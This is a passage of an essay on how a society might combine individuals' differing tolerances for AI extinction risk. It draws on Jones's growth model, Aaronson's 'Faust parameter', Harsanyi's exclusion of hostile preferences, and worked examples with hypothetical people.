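# Should willingness to risk other people's lives count when society decides how much AI risk to accept?

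## The question and the concepts it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer and healthier. Many researchers also think it could kill everyone, because companies may build systems that are far more capable than humans and that pursue goals nobody intended. People have different attitudes to risk, and the chance of catastrophe that the benefits would justify depends partly on those attitudes. But any decision about how fast to build such systems sets one level of risk for everybody, so a society that wants to respect its members' attitudes has to combine them somehow.

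Suppose Anna would accept a 20% chance of human extinction for what advanced AI might bring, such as cures for most diseases. Ben would accept at most 2%. If the world goes ahead at 20%, Ben and his children face a 20% chance of death that he would have refused. Anna's willingness to take the risk is partly a willingness to risk Ben's life. Should society count that part when it decides how much risk to accept, or should it count only the risk she would take with her own life?

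In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone on board. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström adds that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger. Some people would accept a much higher risk than the driver's if the benefit were large enough. One reader of Häggström's blog commented that for a chance to cure the sick, they would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk of extinction and would "seriously think about 20%".

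That reader is one anonymous person, but some prominent people put the danger at close to 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates for a catastrophic outcome of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. AI researchers are less worried overall. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These are all estimates of how likely catastrophe is, whereas Anna's 20% is a tolerance, the highest probability at which she would still go ahead. A person's tolerance can be higher or lower than their estimate of the risk.

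### Utility and the weighted sum

Economists describe attitudes to risk with utilities. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet four conditions for consistency, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities). The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and her rankings must not run in circles. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which of them she prefers. The fourth condition, continuity, rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no gain could justify even a tiny probability of it. Somebody who would refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction for any benefit violates continuity, so the theorem does not cover her.

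A person's utilities reflect their attitude to risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the coin flip has expected utility 0.5, so $50 must have a utility above 0.5, perhaps 0.7. On a graph of utility against money, this person's curve flattens as the amount of money grows, and the more sharply it bends, the more cautious they are.

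The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If all of Anna's utilities are doubled, they still predict every choice she makes. This matters when we compare Anna with Ben, because we can't tell from their own gambles whether one unit on her scale is worth as much as one unit on his.

An aggregator is any rule or body that turns many people's preferences into one social ranking. A referendum is an aggregator, and so is a regulator who surveys the public and then decides. Economic theory mostly works with social welfare functions, formulas that rank outcomes for society from the utilities of its members. The standard one is a weighted sum:

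W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight society gives it. Society ranks gambles by the expected value of W, just as an individual ranks them by the expected value of her own u. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this form in 1955 but left open how to set the weights, as Mori (2026) notes in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*.

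### From gains and losses to a threshold

Take the status quo as zero. If the gamble on AI succeeds, a person gains G units of utility, and if it ends in catastrophe she loses L. With probability p of catastrophe she should accept when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p)G > pL

Moving the terms in p to one side gives G > p(G + L), so she accepts whenever p is below

p* = G / (G + L)

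This p* is her risk tolerance. If Anna puts the loss from catastrophe at 100 and the gain from success at 25, her tolerance is 25/125, or 20%. A person with a 20% tolerance therefore thinks success would add a quarter as much as catastrophe would take away. Ben's tolerance is 2%, so he thinks success would add only one forty-ninth as much. The units cancel, so finding each person's tolerance requires no comparison between people. Tolerance also rises slowly as the gain grows. If Anna's gain doubles to 50, her tolerance rises to a third, and it approaches 100% only if her gain can grow without limit.

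Under a weighted sum, the same formula holds for society, with G as the weighted total of everyone's gains and L as the weighted total of everyone's losses. The result always lies between the lowest and highest individual tolerances, but where it lies depends substantially on the weights. If Anna and Ben have equal weight and each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, their gains are 25 and about 2 units, and the joint threshold is about 12%. If success is instead worth 25 units to each of them, Ben's loss must be 1,225 units to fit his 2% tolerance, and the joint threshold drops to 3.6%, even though both would make the same choices as before. So even a perfect survey of everyone's tolerance would not determine how much risk a society should accept.

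### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to quantify the gain and the loss. He circulated his model as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), then published it in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In the simpler of the two versions of Jones's model, a planner decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Death has a utility of zero. The planner should keep running the AI as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. That means stopping when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. This ratio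 rises as people get richer, because they value staying alive more relative to further consumption, so the planner eventually reaches the stopping point.

How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how sharply the utility curve bends, which economists measure with a coefficient γ (gamma). At γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without any ceiling. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2 utility has a ceiling, however much consumption grows, and the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. At γ = 3 the accepted risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ, because the stopping point is then when a year of life is worth five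 times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times. Jones describes the two yearly risks as "completely made up", so the sensitivity of the results to the assumptions is more informative than any single result.

In the richer version the whole risk falls at once, on the day of adoption. The planner compares welfare without AI, U₀, with welfare after a successful adoption, U₁, and adopts if the probability of extinction is below 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the threshold p* again. With death at zero, the loss from catastrophe is everything people would otherwise have had, U₀, and the gain from success is U₁ − U₀. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest acceptable risks are as follows:

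| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, growing five times as fast is worth only about a twentieth of what people stand to lose, and infinite consumption is not worth much more. Longer lives have a far larger effect, since halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. According to Jones, this is because extra years of life come "in the same units" as the loss from extinction, so their value is not capped as the value of consumption is. Two people with the same temperament could therefore accept very different levels of risk if one expects AI mainly to raise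 incomes and the other expects it mainly to cure diseases.

The model leaves out some important considerations. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. The model also omits the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

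A more basic limit for the dispute between Anna and Ben is that Jones's planner acts for N identical people, who all enjoy the same growth and run the same risk. The model therefore cannot be used to ask whose risk tolerance should count. In the simpler version, N cancels out of the calculation, so one representative person decides for all. Jones does point out that real people would disagree, because poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption and would gamble more readily, while rich or very risk-averse people would hold back. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article that Stanford's business school published in May 2024 and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) republished, he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". He offers no rule for settling such disagreements,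 and a growth model is probably the wrong tool for finding one.

The people in the model also have no feelings about each other, since their utility depends only on their own consumption and on being alive. They can still place a high value on avoiding their own deaths. In a later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, and that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

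### Aaronson's Faust parameter

People can also estimate their own tolerance by introspection. In the February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the maximum probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept "in order that we should all learn the answers" to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. By the threshold formula, a parameter of 0.02 would mean he values those answers at one forty-ninth of everything a catastrophe would destroy.

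Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's forecast of doom. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had not said that. He then gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Using the same figure again probably made the two ideas harder to keep apart.

The term's meaning has since changed, and Häggström uses it for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development in general, where the benefits include protection against other dangers as well as knowledge. He also warns against applying the number to each product separately. If a company is allowed to release a model with a 2% chance of ending the world, it can presumably release the next one on the same terms, and so can its competitors. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of survival is below 50%, so a tolerance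 makes sense only as a limit on the total risk.

### Which preferences to count

Aaronson wanted *all of us* to learn the answers, and the catastrophe would befall all of us too, so his 2% reflects more than his hopes and fears for himself. Self-regarding preferences are about what happens to oneself, while other-regarding preferences are about what happens to other people and may be kind, hostile or moralising. Mori gives the example of a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the wealthy out of a concern for fairness. She gets the policy she prefers but has less to spend. Whether society should regard her as better off depends on which of her preferences it counts.

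The gains and losses in the threshold formula are ambiguous in the same way. Anna's gain may include relief for sick strangers, and Ben's loss may be mostly what would happen to his children. Removing concerns for others could raise or lower a person's tolerance, depending on whether they make up a larger share of the gain or of the loss.

An exclusion rule determines which preferences society leaves out before it combines the rest. The simplest policy is to have no such rule and count everything. Anna's 25 and 100 then go into the sum whatever her reasons, and so do the figures of a man who likes the gamble because it might ruin people he envies. Harsanyi defended a narrower policy, which drops hostile preferences like the envious man's and keeps kind ones. The strictest policy drops all other-regarding preferences, including Anna's compassion. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection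 to what he called external preferences tends to support this policy. Under it, Anna's 20% would count only to the extent that it reflects what she herself stands to gain and lose.

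## What one person's willingness to risk everyone's lives contains

A regulator who wants to ignore people's feelings about each other needs a way to subtract those feelings from the rest. Mori describes an outcome for society as a list of individual outcomes, one per person, covering such things as what each person consumes and how a policy affects them. Under one condition, a person's utility is then a simple sum:

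uᵢ = (utility from own outcome) + (utility from others' outcomes)

One term represents the person's preferences about their own outcome, and the other represents their preferences about everyone else's. Preferences can be split this way if and only if the person does not care about correlation between their own outcome and everyone else's. Mori credits this condition to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who proved the result in 1965.

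Two coin flips show what this means. In one, heads means that everybody lives and tails means that everybody dies. In the other, heads means that Ben alone dies and tails means that Ben alone survives. Ben has a 50% chance of survival in both, and so does everyone else. If he meets Fishburn's condition, he is indifferent between them, so their expected utilities are equal:

u(all live) + u(all die) = u(Ben alone dies) + u(Ben alone survives)

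Moving two terms across gives

u(all live) − u(Ben alone dies) = u(Ben alone survives) − u(all die)

The left side is the value Ben places on his own life when everyone else lives, and the right side is the value he places on it when everyone else is dead. Fishburn's condition requires the two to be equal. Someone who meets it can still care a great deal about other people, and even about fairness among them.

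The condition can fail in ordinary life. Mori mentions school places, since a pupil's view of a school may depend on who else goes there. Extinction is probably a worse case, because many parents would see little point in outliving their children. Suppose a father would lose 28 units if he and his children all died. He would lose 8 from his own death if the children lived, which leaves 20 for theirs. But he might lose 25 if the children died while he lived, and his own death would then add only 3. The total is 28 either way, so his attitude to a gamble on everyone's lives is definite, but his own stake in it could be 8 or 3. If success would bring him 2 units, his tolerance on his own account is 20% with a stake of 8 and 40% with a stake of 3.

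### Ann, Ben and Carl

We assume from here on that the condition holds, so a person's gain from success and loss from catastrophe each divide into a part that concerns them and a part that concerns others. We also assume that somebody can observe the two parts, which is hard when everyone lives or dies together. The parts that concern the person determine how much risk they would tolerate considering only themselves, and the totals determine how much they would tolerate when they also consider others.

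Ann, Ben, and Carl are three new hypothetical people, and this Ben is different from the earlier one. Ann is old and ill. She would lose little in a catastrophe and gain a lot from a cure, and she doesn't care about anyone else. Ben is a parent with most of his life ahead of him, and he would see the end of humanity as a loss beyond his own death. Carl has a moderate amount to gain or lose personally, but he thinks it would be good if machines replaced humanity.

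| Person | Own gain from success | Own loss from catastrophe | Concern for others adds | Tolerance on own account | Tolerance in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 1 | nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | a further loss of 20 | 20% | 7% |
| Carl | 2 | 4 | a benefit of 10 if machines replace humanity | 33% | any probability |

The table assumes that all three people's units are comparable, though the tolerances don't depend on it.

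Ben's full tolerance is 2/(2 + 28), or about 7%. Carl would lose 4 units in a catastrophe but gain 10 from having machine successors, so he would come out 6 ahead. He would gain only 2 from success. He therefore accepts any probability of catastrophe and prefers a higher one. In the threshold formula his loss L is −6, so G + L is negative and the inequality G > p(G + L) holds at every p. If he valued machine successors at 5 instead of 10, he would prefer success to catastrophe but would still accept any risk of catastrophe.

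### Indifference and hostility

Most people would find Ann's 90% tolerance shocking, but even the strictest exclusion rule, which drops every other-regarding preference, would leave it unchanged. Ann is indifferent to other people, so she has no preference about them for the rule to drop. In the additive split, her utility from others' outcomes is the same number whether they live or die, and removing a constant changes none of her choices.

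Ann's embittered neighbour also accepts a 90% risk. His own gain of 9 and loss of 4 would give him a tolerance of 69%, but he would take 3 units of satisfaction in the deaths of people he resents, which reduces his net loss to 1 and raises his tolerance to 90%. If society disregards hostile preferences, his tolerance falls to 69% while Ann's stays at 90%. The people whose lives are at stake have as much reason to fear Ann's vote as his before this exclusion, and more reason to fear hers after it.

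An exclusion rule can only remove preferences, but Ann's attitude is alarming because it lacks concern for others. To lower her figure, society would have to act as if she had that concern, or limit what she may impose on others regardless of her preferences. Both go beyond deciding which of her preferences to count.

The strictest rule changes the other two people's tolerances. It removes Carl's 10 units, so his tolerance falls from any probability to 33%. It also removes Ben's 20 units, so his tolerance rises from 7% to 20%. Ben becomes more willing to gamble with everyone's lives because society has stopped counting his concern for them. The effect on the joint threshold depends on how society combines the three people's preferences.

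It is less clear whether Carl is hostile. He might wish nobody any harm, regret every death, and still think a world of machines would be better. If so, he differs from the neighbour, who wants particular people to suffer, although both would welcome the same event.

### The benevolent gambler

People can also accept a high risk out of kindness. A healthy woman whose own gain is 1 and whose own loss is 9 would have a tolerance of 10% if she considered only herself. But suppose she would also like AI to cure sick strangers. Their cures add 6 to her gain, and the years they would lose in a catastrophe add 4 to her loss, so her full tolerance is 7/(7 + 13), or 35%.

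The strangers' stakes alone would give a tolerance of 60%, and her concern for them raises her own tolerance towards that figure. For anyone who takes other people's gains and losses as those people see them, concern for the sick raises tolerance and concern for healthy children lowers it. But the result always stays between the tolerance that person's own stakes alone would give and the tolerance the other people's stakes alone would give. Carl's concern has no such limit, because his 10 units don't correspond to a gain for any human being.

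People who care about others often don't judge a risk to them as those others would. Mori analyses a society in which everyone cares about everyone else and judges the risks to each person by that person's own attitude to risk. He admits that this is a strong assumption and notes that in many health settings people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. If the woman counted the strangers' lost years at 8 instead of 4, her tolerance would be 29%.

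Whether the benevolent gambler benefits when the strangers recover depends on what welfare is. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reviews the view that a person's welfare consists in getting what they want. The best-known objection to the simplest version is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly want them to be cured. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing. On the simplest version, your life has gone better, which Parfit finds implausible. The gambler's 6 units consist of a great many such recoveries, so the same objection applies to counting them as benefits to her.

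A related objection concerns sacrifice. In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), the philosopher Mark Overvold criticised theories that identify a person's interest with what they most want to do, all things considered, because such theories include altruistic desires. They imply that someone who knows the facts and does what she most wants can't be sacrificing anything. Yet suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The benevolent gambler would go ahead, although she expects a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 1.8 for herself. She seems to be sacrificing 1 unit, but a regulator who measured her interest by her full preference would record this as a benefit to her.

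Heathwood thinks that a desire theory can allow for sacrifice without excluding any desires. If welfare is the sum of all the satisfied desires in a life, the outcome someone most prefers may give her less desire satisfaction overall than another she could have chosen. That answers Overvold's puzzle, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much of her 35% reflects her own stake.

### Estimates of the danger

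A person's vote on whether to build the technology depends on both how likely they think catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. Ben would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 7%, so he will vote to go ahead if he thinks the chance is 1%. The benevolent gambler would accept up to 35%, but she will vote against if she thinks the chance is 50%. In a referendum, Ben would therefore appear more willing to take risks than she is, even though he would accept less risk.

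Exclusion rules apply only to preferences. If somebody wants to go ahead because they have underestimated the danger, the remedy is better evidence. When Mori extends his analysis to people who disagree about probabilities, he therefore gives each person a utility function and a separate set of beliefs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, so such disagreement matters there too. A regulator could therefore ask people only how much risk they would accept and take the estimate of the danger from another source.

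Suppose the regulator used the 2023 survey of AI researchers. At its median estimate of 5%, Ann, Ben and Carl would all go ahead, so the choice of exclusion rule would not change their votes. At its mean of 16.2%, Ben would go ahead only if he considered nobody but himself.

Beliefs about the benefits are harder to remove because they are already part of G. Ann's gain of 9 may rest on a belief that AI would certainly cure her. If a successful AI had only a 10% chance of finding the cure in time, and the cure was all she wanted from it, her expected gain would be 0.9 and her tolerance would drop from 90% to 47%. A survey that measured only her tolerance would not reveal this mistake, which has nothing to do with her attitude to risk.

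### Preferences as evidence of what is good for people

Economists commonly measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. But they reject the idea that welfare is the same as getting what one prefers, because preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

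Ann fully meets the self-interest requirement, but Ben's 7% doesn't, because most of his loss concerns other people. So the person who cares least about others' welfare has the preference that best qualifies as evidence of her own. This makes sense if the goal is to find out what is good for Ann, but it doesn't support letting her preference decide what happens to Ben.

The requirement that people be good judges is a greater obstacle. Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the defence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. This doubt seems serious for AI risk, because nobody has practice weighing a 20% chance of extinction against a doubled lifespan, whereas people make many choices about jobs, cars and medical treatment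 and can learn from the results.

The wording of a question matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who study how to align AI systems with human values, distinguish three meanings of "preference". Elicited preferences are the answers a particular method of asking produces. Welfare preferences concern only the person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences are about what is best overall, including social and moral considerations. In their example, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Those answers are a guide to the users' immediate welfare, but not to whether anyone should release the model, which also depends on legal and moral considerations.

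Ben would accept a 20% risk to his own life but would say the world should run a risk of 7%. Carl would accept 33% for himself and any risk at all for the world. Only Ann would give the same answer for both. Someone who wanted to count only self-regarding preferences would need to ask people what risk they would accept to their own lives. Aaronson's Faust parameter is closer to an answer about what risk the world should run.

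### Whether a parent's fear for a child is self-regarding

So far Ben's 20 units have counted as concern for others. Many parents would disagree and say that their child's death is the worst thing that could happen to *them*.

Heathwood describes a test, proposed by Overvold, under which a desire bears on my welfare only if what I desire cannot come about at a time when I don't exist. Ben's daughter can survive without him, so under this test his wish for her survival is not self-regarding, and his risk tolerance on his own account stays at 20%. Heathwood thinks the test may exclude too much. Some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and it is hard to believe that a win does them no good. Dropping all altruistic desires also excludes too much, because devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children do well.

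Heathwood discusses another proposal, that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you are aware that it has been satisfied. This explains why the recovery of Parfit's stranger doesn't benefit you, and it allows a parent to benefit from a child's success. But in a sudden extinction Ben would never learn that his child had died. The years he would miss with her are part of what he loses by dying, and are already counted in his 8 units. Her death would add nothing to his loss, and his tolerance would again be 20%. Some philosophers reject the awareness requirement because they think a person can be harmed without knowing it, for instance by a spouse's secret affair.

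Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues instead that only desires people have for their own sake bear on their welfare. Besides an object and a strength, he says, a desire can have a target, the person for whose sake someone has it. A parent can want a child to be safe for the child's sake or for the parent's own, as when they say "please wear a helmet for me". Barrett thinks this explains why we benefit when things go well for people close to us but not, normally, for a stranger on a train. It also explains what Overvold's test gets wrong about duty. My doing my duty requires me to exist, so the test counts it as good for me even when it does me serious harm.

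Barrett argues that a father may want his daughter's safety for his own sake and still want it as an end in itself, not just as a way to avoid grief. If that is right, a desire's target, meaning the person for whose sake it is held, is a basic fact about the desire, and a regulator can't infer it from what the desire is about. Mori's additive split nevertheless sorts preferences by whose outcome they concern, so it puts all of Ben's 20 units on the side of others. Barrett could put any share of them on Ben's own side. If half belonged there, Ben's loss on his own account would be 18 and his tolerance 10%. If all of them did, his tolerance would be 7%, the same as when his preferences are counted in full.

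Ben probably couldn't say what the share is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a parent's concern for a child's well-being as constitutive, unlike cases where other people influence our preferences only because going along with them is convenient. If they are right, there may be no separate set of preferences that Ben would have if he were not a father, and the 20% might not describe anyone.

A generous boundary also has a drawback. Barrett allows that achieving a personal project benefits the person who wants it for their own sake. Suppose Carl has spent his career building machines that he hopes will succeed humanity, partly as his own achievement. If 5 of his 10 units were for his own sake, a catastrophe would leave him 1 unit ahead counting only his own interests, and he would accept any risk even after society had dropped every other-regarding preference. One could try to exclude him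 because he would be dead by the time the machines took over. Barrett leaves open whether satisfying a desire after someone's death can benefit them, though he is inclined to think it can't. But this reason would also exclude Ben's fear for a child who outlived him, even by a minute, because Ben would be dead too.

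## Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

Harsanyi's 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* sets out a version of utilitarianism that ranks policies by the average utility of everyone in society. Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted it in *Utilitarianism and beyond* as one of two modern defences of utilitarianism. Before taking the average, Harsanyi leaves out only hostile preferences, those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He keeps kind preferences whoever they concern, so a regulator who follows him doesn't have to decide whether a parent's fear for a child is self-regarding.

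Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences because he thinks utilitarian duties to other people rest on "a general goodwill and human sympathy". If I wish someone well, I have a reason to help him get what he wants, but my goodwill can't oblige me to help him hurt a third person out of sheer malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and all his wants except the hostile ones count like anyone else's.

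Harsanyi knew he had a list of examples, not a general principle. In a footnote he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we must respect only people's legitimate interests. That principle would exclude malicious preferences and perhaps many others, but Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a good theory of legitimate interests would be a major advance for utilitarianism, but he left that task for another occasion.

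### Preferences formed in error or haste

Harsanyi separately corrects for preferences that people would give up if they thought harder. He distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Only true preferences go into the average. Harsanyi believes that this still makes each person the final judge of his own good, because it overrules a preference only by appeal to that person's own deeper preferences. Malice needs a separate rule because a man may know all the facts, think calmly and still want his neighbour to suffer.

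The economist Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticized an earlier version of this correction from Harsanyi's 1976 book of essays, which defined true preferences by "due reflection" and "all relevant information". Heath asks how much reflection is due, and who decides which information is relevant. Harsanyi wants a moral observer to judge each person's situation by that person's own tastes. But if there are several possible versions of a person, some reasonable and some not, the observer must choose which one to imagine being, and Heath thinks the observer can choose only by his or her own standards. Heath also sees a threat to liberty, and asks whether the state could force people to sell their land at a reasonable price, or visit the dentist twice a year, on the grounds that their refusal was irrational.

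Heath also calls the definition circular, which seems wrong, because Harsanyi defines true preferences by information and reflection and only then requires that moral rules satisfy them. The worry about standards is more serious, and Harsanyi later conceded part of it. In his 1992 working paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he accepts that an observer can correct someone else's preferences only by the best information the observer has, so observers with different information will reach different results. For example, regulators who disagreed about whether AI would cure Ann would attribute different tolerances for AI risk to her.

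When a regulator ignores a rash vote to gamble with everyone's lives, the voter still controls his own life, so the threat to liberty is smaller than in the cases that worry Heath, where people mostly risk harming themselves. The libertarian principle Heath quotes protects an irrational refusal only if it doesn't interfere with anybody else's freedom. Harsanyi makes a similar distinction in the 1992 paper. He opposes coercing people for their own good unless they would otherwise do themselves intolerable damage, but he allows coercion to protect innocent bystanders from serious harm.

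### Four reasons for accepting a catastrophe risk

Harsanyi's rule clearly excludes malice, which lowers the embittered neighbour's tolerance. But hostility can also make people more cautious. Suppose a man would gain 4 units from success and lose 16 in a catastrophe, so his tolerance is 20% before counting any envy. He envies the founders of AI companies, and seeing them grow richer would cancel 3 of the 4 units he gains. Counting his envy, his tolerance is 1/17, or about 6%. Under Harsanyi's rule the envy is dropped and his tolerance returns to 20%, so excluding hostile preferences can make society accept more risk.

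The correction for error and haste covers only some forms of recklessness. A man might accept a 20% risk in the excitement of a product launch but only 5% after a week's thought. The 5% is then closer to his true preference. Someone in a panic might need correcting in the other direction. Harsanyi later added that society should disregard preferences based on self-deception, as when people talk themselves into tastes they consider fashionable. Someone whose friends admire boldness might talk himself into accepting 20% in the same way. The correction doesn't apply to someone who has studied the subject for years, is calm and would still accept a 20% risk to everyone's lives.

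Ann's indifference falls under neither rule. She wants a cure, and anyone who wished her well would want her to have it. Harsanyi applies the argument from goodwill only to harm done out of ill will, though one could try to extend it, since goodwill towards Ann hardly obliges anyone to endanger Ben for her. In his theory, Ben is protected because his loss also counts, with the same weight as Ann's gain. To exclude her preference because acting on it would endanger Ben, a regulator would need the test of legitimate interests that Nelson never supplied.

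Carl is the hardest of the four to classify. He wishes for machine successors, which are worth 10 units to him. If he regrets every death, this wish involves no sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If it is also a personal preference, Harsanyi's rule counts it in full, and Carl accepts any probability of catastrophe.

It could also be a moral view. Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences, which favour oneself, one's family and one's friends, from moral preferences, which give everyone's interests equal weight. Utilities represent only personal preferences. A moral preference already ranks outcomes for society, so it is an alternative to the average and can't be part of it. If Carl expects the machines to have interests of their own, his disagreement with Ben is partly about whose interests belong in the average. If he simply thinks that a world of brilliant machines would be finer, Harsanyi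 has no place for his view. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi wanted moral evaluation to depend only on individuals, without appeal to "impersonal cultural values".

Either way, treating the wish as a moral view takes the 10 units out of Carl's utility and reduces his tolerance to 33%. So Carl has much more influence if he describes his conviction as something he personally wants. This is a flaw in the rule, because a regulator has no obvious way to check whether the conviction is a personal want or a moral view.

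### Whether taking a risk shows how strongly someone cares

John Rawls and others objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities merely measure people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. This objection would apply even to risk tolerances that Harsanyi's rules don't exclude. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi replies that the utilities also explain those attitudes. He imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so the ticket makes sense only if winning matters at least 1,000 times as much to him as losing $5. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car and can spare $5 without going short of food or rent.

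Harsanyi concludes that willingness to take large risks is a sign of intense desire, and that society should give intense desires priority. His example is a person who has risked his life for a university education by escaping from a despotic government that tried to deny him one. In an earlier, weaker version, which Heath quotes from the 1976 book, the person only "would be prepared to face very considerable personal and financial risks" if he had to. People who say they would accept a 20% chance of extinction are more like the person in the earlier version, since they can name any figure without taking any risk.

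Suppose the student accepted a 20% chance of being shot at the border. By the threshold formula, his education must be worth at least a quarter as much to him as his life. But the formula only gives a ratio, so a high tolerance for risk can mean that he has a lot to gain or little to lose. Mr X's ticket has the same ambiguity, which is why Harsanyi mentions both the car and the spare $5. To infer how strongly the student wants his education, we have to assume that he values his life about as much as other young people do. Harsanyi defends such assumptions with his "similarity postulate", by which we should assume that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same after allowing for differences in taste, education and so on. He admits that nobody can test this directly.

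The inference fails when the life at risk is someone else's. Suppose the student sends a guide ahead to draw the guards' fire, with a 20% risk to the guide and none to himself. If the student's own death would be a loss of 100 units to him, running the risk himself would show that his education was worth at least 25. But if the guide's death would be a loss of only 0.4 units to him, sending the guide shows only that it is worth at least 0.1. His choice could mean that he is desperate to study or that he cares little about the guide. The similarity postulate does little to settle which, because people differ far more in their concern for strangers than in their attachment to their own lives.

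In the AI gamble people risk their own lives along with everyone else's, so accepting the risk is still some evidence of how much they want success. If Anna accepts a 20% risk and wishes nobody ill, success must be worth at least a quarter as much to her as her own life. Any concern she has for others can only raise that minimum. This reasoning fails for Carl, who accepts the risk because he would welcome the result of a catastrophe. Ann's acceptance is only weak evidence that she strongly wants success, because she has so little life left to lose.

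Anna also differs from the student because she asks society to actually take the risk. Society can give him an education without anyone getting shot, since the danger he faced is only evidence of how much he wants it. If Anna badly wants cures, that is a good reason to fund medical research, and perhaps to accept some risk for everyone. But Harsanyi's argument from intensity doesn't reduce the loss to Ben.

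### The conflict with the Pareto condition

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955, his main mathematical argument for adding up utilities, contains no step that removes hostile preferences. He restates it in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences, and the moral preferences of whoever judges for society, satisfy the usual consistency conditions for choices among gambles. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which requires the judge to prefer A to B if at least one person does and nobody prefers B to A. The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. If society must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

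Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain with fruit why the utilities add. One person likes apples, another likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person's chances are the same in both gambles, so by the Pareto condition the gambles are equally good. If we give two coconuts a value of zero, then

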